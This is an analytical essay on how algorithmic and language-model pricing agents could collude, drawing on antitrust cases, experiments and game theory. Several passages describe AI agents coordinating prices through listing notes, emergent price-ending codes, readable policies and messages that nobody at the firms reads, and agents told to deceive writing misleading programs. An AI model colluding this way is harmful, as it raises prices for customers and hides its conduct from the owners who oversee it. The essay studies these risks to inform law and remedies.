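Companies used prices and bids to signal to rivals long before language models existed. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) mentions two American examples. Airlines announced future fares, and bidders for radio spectrum added a few digits to multi-million-dollar bids as messages to other bidders.

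The airlines filed their fares with the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they jointly owned. The company sent the fares to all of them and to travel agents' booking systems. A fare could have a first ticket date, before which nobody could buy it, and a last ticket date, after which it lapsed. It could also have a footnote code that referred to these dates. In 1992 the US Department of Justice sued the company and eight airlines, alleging that they had used the dates and codes to negotiate with one another.

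Suppose two airlines, North and South, both charge 200 on a route. North files a fare of 300 with a first ticket date two weeks away. South can file 300 for the same date, propose 250 by filing that instead, or do nothing. If North dislikes the response, it can withdraw its fare or postpone the date before it loses any passengers. The footnote codes also allowed airlines to link routes. If South cuts its fare on a route that matters to North, North can match the cut and retaliate with a low fare from South's main airport, giving both fares the same footnote code and a last ticket date. South can infer from the shared code that the second cut is a response to its own, and from the date that North is willing to end both cuts.

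The airlines settled without a trial, the last of them in 1994, so no court decided whether the filings had created an agreement. They accepted limits on announcing fares in advance and on linking fares with codes. Under Page's test, much depends on whether travellers could use the information. A traveller might want to know that a fare will rise in two weeks, much as the paper makers wanted to know next quarter's price of pulp. But if the airline revises the fare several times before anyone can buy it, the announcement is of little use to travellers, though still quite useful to competitors.

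The European Commission dealt with a similar practice among container shipping lines in 2016. The lines regularly announced intended rate increases, but not the final price. The Commission worried that customers learned little from these announcements, while the lines could use them to test one another's pricing intentions. It closed the case after the lines promised to announce fuller prices no more than 31 days before they took effect, and to treat those prices as binding maximums. This made the announcements more useful to customers and prevented a line from announcing a price to see how its competitors would react and then charging more. But because the case ended in commitments, it did little to clarify when a public signal is a concerted practice.

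### Bids with an address in the last three digits

In an auction that began in 1996, the Federal Communications Commission sold mobile-phone licences for hundreds of local markets at the same time. Bidders could see who had bid what after each round, and could choose their bids to the dollar. Each market had a number, such as 264 for Lubbock, Texas, and 13 for Amarillo.

According to a 1998 Department of Justice complaint, Mercury PCS was bidding against High Plains Wireless for a spectrum license in Lubbock. Mercury then began bidding for the Amarillo license, which High Plains wanted, and ended those bids in 264, the market number for Lubbock. It ended its Lubbock bids in 013, the market number for Amarillo. The Department alleged that the companies used these bids to agree that High Plains would stop bidding for Lubbock and Mercury would stop bidding for Amarillo. Mercury settled, so the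 allegation never went to trial.

Mercury's bidding for Amarillo was a real threat because it raised the price High Plains would have to pay, and Mercury risked winning a licence it did not want. Mercury used the last three digits of the bids, which added at most 999 dollars, to explain what the threat was for.

The digits do not fit neatly into Page's categories. The two companies did not need to arrange a code, because the auctioneer had already published the market numbers. The signal was therefore closer to a conventional one, at least among people who knew those numbers. However, the choice of digits did not help the government sell its licences. The Commission later restricted bidders to preset amounts, which removed the spare digits without otherwise changing the auction.

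### Announcements compared with conversation

In 2011, Harrington and colleagues tested how well such signals work compared with open conversation. In their experiment, 242 students at Chapman University in California played the sellers in 101 small markets. Computerised customers bought from the cheapest seller first, and their total demand at a price P was 150 − P. The sellers could supply a few units at a cost of 10 each and many more at 54. Competition should therefore bring the price to 54 or 55, while 102 would maximise joint profit. Each market ran for at least 40 periods and then had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each period.

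In some of the markets, the sellers could not communicate. In others, each seller could announce a single number before every period, the price it intended to charge, but did not have to charge that price. In the rest, the sellers could chat online for 60 seconds before each period. The table gives average prices in periods 21 to 40, after the sellers had time to learn the game. A dash marks a combination that the researchers did not run.

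| Sellers | No communication | Price announcements | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with equal costs | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Two with different costs | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| Three with equal costs | 56.3 | 57.7 | — |
| Four with equal costs | — | 59.2 | 93.4 |

For two sellers with equal costs, the average of 79.5 combines two different outcomes. Five of the twelve pairs settled on high, identical prices, and five stayed near the competitive price apart from some failed attempts to raise it. With so few pairs, the increase from 69.5 is not statistically significant. But the two sellers also charged the same price above the competitive level more often, in 9.0 of the last twenty periods with announcements and 18.3 with chat, compared with 3.5 without communication.

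Announcements also produced a statistically significant increase in prices when the two sellers had different costs. But the sellers hardly ever charged the same price, and they did not earn the high, stable profits expected from successful collusion. Harrington and colleagues suggest that such sellers may need to settle how to divide the customers as well as what to charge, and a single number cannot express both. Sellers who could chat did find ways to divide the customers. One pair took turns, with one seller charging 102 while the other stayed out of the market for that period.

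With three or four sellers, announcements had almost no effect. The researchers think the second seller may believe the first one's announcement but doubt that the third does. Groups of four sellers who could chat overcame this problem, and half of these groups charged an average of 102 or more.

These results support the law's emphasis on conversation, at least for people in markets with more than two sellers. Harrington and colleagues admit, however, that announcements seem to have worked for the airlines, which differed from one another far more than the students did. One possible reason is that an airline could file many fares, with dates and codes, and revise them after seeing the replies, while a student could announce only one number per period.

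A language-model agent can say far more in public than an airline could in its price announcements. A product listing has room for a paragraph, so the agent's public posts could resemble the chat in this experiment more than those announcements. Courts have tolerated public announcements partly because customers use them. That tolerance has also been fairly safe because a list of prices is a clumsy way to negotiate, but it would be less safe if agents could negotiate in the text around the prices. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents that had lost their direct channels used a public board to match prices to the penny.

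### A price rise and a listing note

Suppose A's agent raises its price from 12 to 20 at 9 a.m. and leaves it there, and B's agent follows at 10. This is lawful in the United States. *Ten Design Guidelines to Mitigate the Risk of AI Pricing Tool Noncompliance* (Donoho, 2025) quotes Richard Posner's opinion in the text-message case, which allows a firm to raise its price "counting on its competitors to do likewise", as long as it does not communicate with them about it. Page would reach the same result, because customers can buy at A's new price and need to know it.

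Now suppose that A's agent raises its price from 12 to 20 for one minute at 4 a.m. every day. B's agent, which checks A's price every minute, starts to do the same. After a week, both stay at 20 all day. As in the first version, only prices have moved, but no customer bought anything at the night-time price or learned anything from it, so the brief increase is much more like a private message. An investigator would have to rule out that the agent was measuring demand, since pricing software often changes a price briefly for that purpose. But a test at an hour with no customers can't measure demand, and the agent's reasoning trace might show why it raised the price.

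In another case, A's agent adds the note "we match anyone who holds 20" to its product listing. Shops often promise to match any lower price, which helps customers who have found a better offer, though competitors also learn from it that undercutting will gain them little. A's note promises to match a high price. Customers gain nothing from that, and only another seller can "hold" 20. If B's agent reads the note and moves to 20, the two have probably formed a tacit agreement as Page defines it, even though the note was public. Zheng's test supports the same conclusion, since a reasonable person would see the note's purpose.

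If B ignores the note, A may still have made an unlawful invitation to collude. Harrington and colleagues cite two such cases that the FTC brought against companies for announcing a pricing strategy, Valassis in 2006 and U-Haul in 2010. Valassis printed the coupon booklets that come with newspapers, and had one main competitor. On a public conference call with investors, its chief executive described a new minimum price and said Valassis would return to its earlier, lower prices if the competitor kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The FTC considered that he had told investors more about the company's plans than they needed to know. Both companies settled.

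A capable agent could signal to a competitor less obviously by writing, "Our price is 20, and we expect to keep it there while the market remains stable." That helps a customer decide whether to buy now or next month, but the competitor can read it as a promise to stay at 20 for as long as the competitor does. Language models are good at writing sentences that serve two audiences, so a court that accepted any benefit to customers as a defence would excuse almost every note of this kind. A better test is how much customers would lose if the agent had to state the same facts without the condition about a stable market. Here they would lose very little, because "we expect to charge 20 until the end of next month" would help them plan at least as well.

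A firm can block private messages from competitors, but its agent has to read their listings to learn their prices, and it may also take in any note placed there. The firm can prevent this by having other software extract the price and pass only the number to the agent. If it has not done so, investigators can rerun the agent with and without the note to test the note's effect, as they could with a private message.

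### A number code that nobody chose

Removing the text does not help if the agents can signal through the prices themselves. Suppose firms A and B each use an agent that has changed its price every hour for months. By chance, A's price ended in 7 cents a few times just before it rose. B's agent, which has the price history in its input, began to raise its own price whenever a 7 appeared. A's agent then noticed that its increases lasted longer when a 7 came first, and began to use that ending on purpose, without either firm knowing about the signal.

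This case is hypothetical, and agents that can send e-mails don't need such a code. Some evidence suggests that agents can settle into a pattern quickly without exchanging text. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two agents running on Google's Gemini choose how much to produce of two products. The agents saw past prices and quantities but could not send messages. When their instructions emphasised efficiency, each agent took over one product by the second round. When they were instructed to dominate the competitor, they had only partly divided the products by round five. The result seems to rest on one ten-round run of each prompt, and Jain and Kiran report no prices or profits, so it is weak evidence that the division was collusive. It does suggest that agents may need very little history to find a pattern that suits both.

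By Page's definition, the 7 is not a prearranged signal, because these agents never agreed on its meaning. Yet they now use it exactly as they would if they had. One could instead call it a conventional signal, with a convention that only two agents share. Similarly, people can conclude an agreement with a nod even though nobody held a meeting to decide that a nod means yes.

That argument could be too broad. The owners of two neighbouring filling stations also learn from experience that a price rise by one invites the other to follow. If every meaning that rivals learn through repetition made a signal conventional, ordinary tacit collusion would count as agreement, a result the courts have rejected. The 7 differs from a petrol price, which drivers need to see, because no customer benefits when a price ends in 7 instead of 6. How the code arose is therefore less important than whether it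 has any use apart from coordination.

On that view, the code satisfies Sethi's definition of a tacit agreement, because it is a useless mechanism that a court could easily remove. It comes close to satisfying Page's definition, but Page also requires rivals to communicate consciously. A's agent might meet that condition if its reasoning trace showed that it chose the 7 so that B would follow. If both agents merely responded to patterns in the data, it is doubtful that either communicated consciously. Zheng's test is no easier to apply, since a reasonable person who saw a price of 14.07 would suspect nothing, but one who had also studied months of prices might become suspicious.

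Signalling through price endings is easier to remedy than to classify. A court or a marketplace could make sellers round their prices to the nearest 10 cents, much as the Federal Communications Commission limited bids to preset amounts. If prices then fell towards the competitive level, that would be evidence that the endings had helped to keep them up. The agents might find another code, perhaps using the minute at which they change a price, but each such restriction leaves them fewer ways to signal and does customers almost no harm.

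### Raising a price because rivals will follow

The FTC is pursuing a claim against Amazon that requires neither an agreement nor a message. The *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Counts XIV, XV, and XIX* (2025) summarises the allegations that Amazon found in the early 2010s that many other online shops raised their prices when it did, and that it then built an algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to predict where this would happen. According to the complaint, as quoted by GeekWire, the algorithm raised the prices of the products it had identified and kept them high once other shops had followed. The FTC puts Amazon's excess profit at more than a billion dollars, according to Fortune (2023).

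In the two-seller example, Amazon's algorithm estimated π. A price rise that nobody follows loses sales, so a company with a vast range of products gains by testing price rises only on those where rivals are likely to follow. The other shops did not need to know that Amazon was making predictions about them.

Amazon disputes this account. Its spokesman told Insurance Journal (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, which he said was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from driving some prices unsustainably low. He said the company had stopped using it several years earlier. The FTC (2023) alleges in its complaint that Amazon could turn it back on.

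The FTC brought this claim only under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the ban on unfair methods of competition that it also uses against invitations to collude. Amazon asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that a district court could not decide what new kinds of conduct are "unfair", that the claim contradicted settled precedent, and that the claim was too late. In a brief, Amazon (2024) argued that no court had ever been the first to find conduct unfair under Section 5 if the Sherman Act allowed it. In the *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024), Judge John Chun let the claim proceed. On the first objection, he reasoned that the 1972 U.S. Supreme Court decision Amazon relied on did not bar district courts from deciding what is unfair, and that Congress had since authorised the FTC to seek injunctions from them. Donoho summarises the ruling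 as holding that tacit collusion together with an anticompetitive intent or purpose is enough to state a claim.

The requirement of purpose matters a great deal because ordinary pricing can rest on the same prediction as Project Nessie. A filling station owner might raise the price because the station opposite usually follows, and Posner's opinion allows that under the Sherman Act. In Amazon's case, the FTC can point to a tool that it says the company built for this strategy. A language-model agent told to maximise profit could discover the strategy itself, and its owner might never have had such a purpose. The only record of one might be in the agent's reasoning trace.

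Section 5 could still apply to sellers that other laws don't cover. The FTC also alleges that Amazon's retail arm automatically copied the lowest price it found elsewhere, never undercut it, and copied increases as readily as cuts. Chun allowed that allegation to proceed under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, as part of a claim that Amazon maintained a monopoly. If a small seller's agent followed the same rule without any agreement, the seller would have no monopoly to maintain, and the FTC would need a Section 5 theory like the one it is using against Project Nessie.

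Chun has since dismissed consumer-protection claims that New Jersey and Pennsylvania based on the algorithm, but the FTC's own claim has survived so far. *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit* (Riley, 2026) reports that Amazon asked him on 16 October 2026 to remove the FTC's claim before trial. In late November, the two sides were still contesting each other's attempts to narrow the case, according to *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial* (Koenig, 2026). Chun will decide the trial without a jury, and it is due to begin on 29 March 2027, according to *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (MLex).

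## Agents that can read or predict each other's policies

According to the FTC, Amazon's algorithm had to predict from past behaviour which shops would follow a price rise. An agent that can read a rival's pricing policy can check directly whether the rival would follow a rise. If each seller can also publish its own policy, the two can reach a price of 20 even in a market that opens only once, where neither could punish the other later.

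### Two policies that match

In game theory, a program equilibrium is a stable outcome among players whose strategies are programs that can read one another. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) bases the idea on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that can be compared with other files.

Suppose the two sellers compete for a single period, and each publishes this policy before the market opens: charge 20 if the rival's policy is the same as this one, otherwise charge 10. The texts match, so both charge 20 and each earns 500. If B publishes anything else, such as a policy of always charging 19.99, the texts differ and A charges 10. B then sells nothing at any price above 10, makes no profit at 10 and loses money below it, so it earns at best nothing instead of 500.

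When the sellers could choose only prices, undercutting earned almost 1,000. It no longer does, because B can't change its policy without changing A's price. The sellers need no later periods, so their patience doesn't matter, and they need no messages apart from the policies themselves.

The two sellers still have to settle on a price. The same policy with 15 in place of 20 is just as stable, and so is a pair of policies that always charge 10. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players can bring about, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to hold its profit down. For the two sellers that minimum is zero, which leaves all thousand prices between 10 and 20. Their policies must also be worded identically, which would almost certainly not happen if the firms wrote them separately. In practice, one firm would publish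 its policy first and the other would copy it, or both would take the text from a common source.

The policies must also be binding. If B could publish the matching text and charge 19.99 anyway, it would earn almost 1,000. Tennenholtz avoids this by having a computer run the programs that the players submit. A marketplace could also make policies binding if it ran its sellers' pricing software and let them inspect one another's. Posting a prompt on a firm's website would not be enough, because nobody outside the firm can check that its agent uses that prompt.

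### Policies that reason about each other

Exact matching fails when two policies differ only in wording. B might write "charge 10 unless the rival's policy is the same as this one, in which case charge 20". This means the same as A's policy, but the texts differ, so both sellers charge 10.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removed the need for identical code by having programs look for proofs about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". As a pricing policy, DupocBot would search for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its rival will charge 20 when facing it. It would charge 20 if it found one and 10 otherwise.

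When two such policies meet, each seller searches for a proof that the other will charge 20, and charges 20 only if it finds one. Both searches succeed if the length limit is generous enough, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. Here the statement is "both charge 20", and the two policies imply that if a short enough proof of it exists, both sellers will find it and charge 20. A seller with this policy is also safe from undercutting, because it charges 20 only when its rival is certain to do so.

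A policy can also simulate its rival instead of proving things about it. If both policies always did this, each simulation would start another and neither would ever set a price. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that avoid this by sometimes cooperating without running a simulation. For example, a seller's policy might charge 20 without simulating 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulate the rival and charge 20 if the simulated rival does and 10 if not. If both sellers use this policy, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that charges 20 without simulating, so every earlier step also charges 20.

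A rival that always charged 19.99 would succeed in undercutting only 5 per cent of the time, and would earn about 50 on average instead of 500. Constant undercutting would pay only if the chance of charging 20 outright were above one half. The chance of simulating again therefore plays the same role as δ, the weight on future profit, in the repeated game, where the threshold was also one half. With three sellers, each simulation may have to start two more. If the chance of charging 20 outright is 5 per cent, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the expected number grows without limit unless the designers change the method.

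Neither approach transfers easily to a pricing agent built on a language model. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulating a rival would require a copy of its model, instructions and data.

### Policies in plain language

The agent's instructions, which the firm wrote in ordinary language, would be the easiest thing for a rival to read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as "approximate interpreters" of such policies. A model can recognize that two differently worded policies mean the same thing, so they don't have to match exactly, but it can also misread them.

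There is some evidence on how accurately language models can predict the behaviour of policies written as code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, asking whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. This task is easier than judging a policy that reacts to the model's own, and newer models may do better.

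The scheme would still work for the two sellers if each agent misjudged the other's policy 12 per cent of the time. Two sellers that both mean to charge 20 would judge each other correctly in 77 per cent of cases and earn about 387 on average. A seller that always undercuts would fool its rival in 12 per cent of cases and earn about 120. Undercutting would be more profitable only if the agents misjudged each other more than about 27 per cent of the time.

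A seller might try to mislead agents that read its policy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's code from the previous round. Agents told to deceive wrote more programs designed to mislead a reader, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. Being able to read code did not guarantee cooperation either. In simulations of how a mixed population would evolve, cooperative agents could compete successfully in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but agents that maximised their own score took over in a more complicated game.

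*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested strategies written in plain language. In each round, one player held a sum of money and could either share it equally with another player or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies, which were short documents, and decided what the first player's strategy required. The two strategies that ignored the other player's document, one that always shared and one that never did, finished last of the nine. Only the strategy that always shared gave anything to the one that never did.

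One of Glass's strategies was to share exactly when the other player would share with it. If two copies of it meet, the text is consistent with both sharing and both keeping. Opus interpreted this as both sharing. A pricing policy of "charge 20 if our rival would charge 20 to us" is ambiguous in the same way, so the price would depend on how the model reading it tends to resolve the ambiguity. One model interpreted every document in Glass's main tournament, so differences between interpreters could not cause the two sides of a pair to disagree. Two firms using different models might disagree, and the one that charged 20 would then sell nothing.

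### Policies that rivals work out over time

In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) drops the assumption that firms publish their policies. In his model, firms commit to pricing algorithms in the short run, competitors may discover those algorithms over time, and firms can revise their own. He concludes that, within certain parameter ranges, pricing algorithms "not only facilitate collusion but inevitably lead to it".

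An example from his slides shows why. Two firms each choose a high or a low price. They earn 2 a day each if both are high and 1 each if both are low. If only one is low, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Firm 1's algorithm copies its rival so quickly that a price cut earns firm 2 only 1, even on the first day. Firm 2 has discovered this and can now revise its own algorithm. Let µ be the chance that firm 1 revises its algorithm before the second day. If firm 2 chooses the low price, Salcedo puts its profit over the two days at no more than

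1 + (1 − µ) · 1 + µ · 3 = 2 + 2µ.

If firm 1's rival chooses the high price, it earns 2 on the first day and 2 on the second unless firm 1 revises, which happens with probability µ. Its expected earnings are therefore at least 4 − 2µ, even if a revision leaves it with nothing on the second day. The high price is better whenever µ is below one half. A firm stuck at low prices can therefore install an algorithm that rewards high prices, wait for its rival to learn how the algorithm works, and expect the rival to raise its price.

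Salcedo assumes that competitors can discover a firm's pricing policy and that the firm cannot change it quickly. Pricing agents built on language models fit the first assumption better than the second. A competitor might discover an agent's policy from a leaked prompt, or by changing its own price and watching the response. But a firm can rewrite a prompt in a minute. If rivals expect this, µ is high, and they have less reason to trust what they have discovered.

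### An offer to whoever copies it

Shops have long published conditional pricing policies as price-matching guarantees. Suppose A charges 20 and promises to match any lower price. If B cuts its price to 19, A's customers claim the difference and stay. B still serves only 50 customers, now at a margin of 9, and earns 450 instead of 500. Like the matching policies, the guarantee removes the gain from undercutting within a single period. But it depends on customers bothering to claim. If a tenth of A's 50 customers go to B instead, B can charge 19.99, serve 55 people and earn about 549.

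Competition law ordinarily treats such a guarantee as the shop's own decision, even if the shop opposite offers one too. One could defend the published policies in the same way, because each seller announced how it would set its own price and then did so.

The two announcements have different audiences, however. Customers can use a price-matching guarantee, but they can't use "charge 20 if the rival's policy is the same as this one", because only a competitor can satisfy that condition. Under Page's definition of a tacit agreement, publishing that policy communicates a competitive intention without benefiting anyone else, and a rival that adopts it has accepted by conduct, like the finder of the lost dog in Posner's example.

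Exact matching is technically fragile, but that fragility makes it good evidence of agreement. If B's policy repeats A's word for word, B can hardly claim it would have written the same text independently, because the text is useless unless a rival has it too. The evidence is weaker if both firms took the policy from a common template at the same time, since neither was responding to the other. *Interstate Circuit* might still apply if each firm knew its competitors were being offered the template, because the distributors in that case conspired by knowingly joining a common plan. The evidence is weaker still if B wrote its own policy, which searches for a proof about A's, since B then copied nothing.

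If A never published its policy and B's agent inferred it from A's prices, A made no offer for B to accept. B adapted to what it had learned about a competitor, which both American and European law allow. Firms in Salcedo's model mostly discover each other's policies this way, although a firm that deliberately made its algorithm easy to decode would be closer to publishing it.

Where rivals publish such policies, a court could forbid sellers to make their prices depend on a rival's policy, or a marketplace could stop showing sellers one another's instructions. Customers would lose nothing, and regulators could still inspect the instructions in private. Simulations of the prisoner's dilemma by Duclaux and colleagues offer some support for restricting what agents know about each other. Giving programs more information about their opponents increased both the cooperation that could last and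 the cooperation that emerged. The simulations used small formal programs, though, so the result may not carry over to language models.

### Rivals that run the same model

Hiding the policies does not prevent collusion if an agent can use its own reasoning to predict what its rival will do. Two agents that run on the same model might both choose 20 because each expects the other to reason as it does.

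*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reason in this way. Nine models played a one-round prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at a similarity of 80, but never at 100.

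Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning of the six is sound, because choosing 20 does not cause the rival to choose 20. Even if it is sound, it supports a high price less well than it supports cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a seller is choosing between 20 and some lower price, and believes that its rival will make the same choice with probability s. If m is the margin at the lower price, charging 20 is better when

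s > 2m / (10 + m).

The value of s must be above 75 per cent against a lower price of 16, above about 95 per cent against 19, and above 99.95 per cent against 19.99. Most of the models switched within a range that includes 75 per cent. Smaller undercuts are harder to deter because the seller loses almost nothing if its rival undercuts too. Real pricing agents can set prices to the cent, so a strong resemblance between them may not be enough to prevent undercutting.

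An agent may also act on a resemblance that does not exist. Kundu and colleagues found that the Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. A note in a product listing that names the model setting the price could therefore influence a competitor's agent, whether or not the note was true, even though customers don't need that information. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players.

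### Markets with one model and markets with several

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested how sharing a model affects prices in a market like that of Fish and colleagues, but with four sellers. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised joint profit was 2.05. The agents saw everyone's past prices but could not communicate. Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum, and ran each market 20 times for 200 periods. The table shows eight of the eleven combinations. The profit column gives the sellers' profit above the competitive level as a share of the most they could have gained together.

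| Models setting the four prices | Average price | Share of the possible gain in profit | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
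| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The Claude and Gemini markets weaken the earlier suggestion that silent collusion becomes difficult with more sellers. Most of Lee's markets that settled did so within about 30 periods, far sooner than the four DeepSeek agents in Keppo and colleagues' study. How many sellers can collude silently evidently depends a good deal on which model they use.

Sharing a model gave sellers a common starting price. Every Gemini agent in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude agent opened at 2.50, before seeing a rival's price. This was a shared habit and shows no sign of foresight, since both prices are above the most profitable one. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing.

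If identical models colluded by predicting each other, mixing models should have lowered prices. On average, mixed markets achieved 31 per cent of the possible gain and single-model markets 40 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, and that result is borderline after allowing for the number of comparisons. Lee attributes the pattern to particular models. Gemini started with high prices and settled on high prices, so the two-model markets that contained it tended to end with higher prices. GPT kept changing its price, which prevented most markets from settling.

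The threat of retaliation probably didn't hold these prices up either. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents that a rival had just undercut lowered their own prices in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents 18 per cent. DeepSeek agents took advantage of this by charging 1.79 on average in the markets they shared with Gemini agents, which charged 1.85. The six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller an advantage worth about a quarter of the possible gain. If a court looked for the firm whose agent had kept the price high, it would find one that profited less than its competitors.

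Lee used a single prompt, and a different wording or a larger model might change the ranking. Running the same model can make agents behave alike, but the result still shows that agents can keep prices high when they run on different models and behave differently.

### Shared services and the missing rim

A general-purpose model does not necessarily pass one customer's data to another. Some pricing services do, because they pool confidential figures from competing firms and use them to recommend a price to each firm. In such hub-and-spoke cases, each firm plainly has an agreement with the service, but a plaintiff usually has to prove the rim, which is the agreement among the competitors themselves.

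The leading example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to large landlords. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp quotes a federal court's 2023 finding that the landlords gave RealPage private data, agreed to set rents using the pooled data, and reasonably believed that their competitors were doing the same. In Hovenkamp's view, the agreement to charge the recommended rents turned an exchange of information, which is often lawful, into price fixing. The landlords' belief about one another also matters, because without it each would have had an arrangement only with RealPage.

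RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), a June briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the consent judgment limits the company to data at least 12 months old, restricts its reports to statewide figures, and appoints a monitor. The judgment does not ban algorithmic pricing. In July 2026 the Department also settled with Willow Bridge, a property manager that had used RealPage's software. Hovenkamp reports that this settlement also restricts the exchange of pricing information between landlords who are able to discuss prices.

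Courts have disagreed about similar services. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, a federal court in Washington State let tenants proceed with a claim that landlords' use of shared software was price fixing that is illegal even without proof of its effects. The court did not decide whether the claim was true. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, which is now final, and *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, courts dismissed claims about hotel pricing software because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged an agreement among the competitors. DLA Piper reads the cases to mean that such an agreement may exist where competitors knowingly contribute private data to a system that shapes one another's prices.

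Hovenkamp thinks *Gibson* was wrong. The hotels did not have to accept the recommended prices, but they did so most of the time, and the software had an "autopilot" that could post prices directly. He also argues that AB 325, California's 2025 amendment to its antitrust law, would change the result. The amendment prohibits distributing "a common pricing algorithm if the person coerces another person" into adopting a recommended price. But by Hovenkamp's own account the hotels were free to refuse, so a plaintiff relying on that provision would still have to show coercion. AB 325 is already being used in a case about software that draws on data from competing petrol stations and can send new prices straight to the pumps.

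None of this covers two sellers who separately buy the same language model and give it only public prices. They have not pooled data or promised anyone that they will follow the model's recommendations, and they may not know what their rival uses. The limits on RealPage's data would have made no difference in Lee's markets, where each agent saw only posted prices and its own results, and nobody coerced anyone.

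The position changes if the provider trains the model on several competitors' confidential prices, a possibility a Justice Department official raised in a 2026 speech. It also changes if a vendor advertises that its pricing agent earns more when competitors use it too. A firm that signs up after reading the advertisement knows that the plan depends on its rivals joining, much as the distributors in *Interstate Circuit* knew.

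Lee's results suggest that requiring competitors to use different models could make collusion worse, since mixing Gemini and Claude brought sellers closer to the maximum joint profit than either model did alone. A regulator would have to test the particular combination of models in each market, and test again whenever a firm changed its model or prompt.

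## Whether a language model can agree, whose agreement it is, and what would prove it

The message cases depend on two assumptions that may be false: that each firm is responsible for what its agent writes, and that "agreed" means as much from an agent as from a manager. Suppose seller A's agent writes on Friday that both sellers should charge 20 from Monday, seller B's agent replies "agreed", and on Monday both charge 20. Nobody at either firm has read the messages or knows that the agents were in contact. If software cannot agree to anything, and no person agreed either, there may be no agreement to punish under Section 1.

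### Harrington's case that nobody agreed

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, reaches that conclusion about an older kind of software. An economist who also helped run the experiment with price announcements, he imagines two online shops whose managers each install a learning program to set prices. Neither manager knows about the other's program or could predict what their own will do. The programs try pricing rules, keep those that earn the most, and settle on rules that reward a rival's high prices and punish low ones. He cites early simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which pairs of programs, choosing only between a high and a low price, took 165,000 periods on average to start colluding, or about 115 days if prices change every minute.

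Harrington argues that the two shops have not violated Section 1. An American court needs evidence that tends to exclude independent action, and the managers acted independently when they installed the programs. Courts also look for an overt act of communication, but the programs received only prices, sales and other data that any competitive market produces. An agreement also requires a mutual understanding. The managers had none, because neither foresaw the collusion, and Harrington doubts that a court would find one in the programs.

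Harrington bases that doubt on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to pass out correct answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Harrington adds that a mutual understanding would take even more, since each program would have to grasp that its rival charges a high price because the rival expects the same in return. He concedes that someone could credibly argue that programs can do this, but he does not expect the argument to persuade a court.

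The point about communication no longer holds once the agents exchange words. Harrington accepts this: he assumes that his programs post no extraneous information, and says that programs which coordinated through "arbitrary messages unrelated to the competitive process" would not comply with the Sherman Act. But this concession is hard to reconcile with his use of Searle. If programs can't understand anything, exchanging messages would bring them no closer to a meeting of minds. For the concession to be right, either messages can create an agreement without understanding in Searle's sense, or software can have whatever understanding the law requires.

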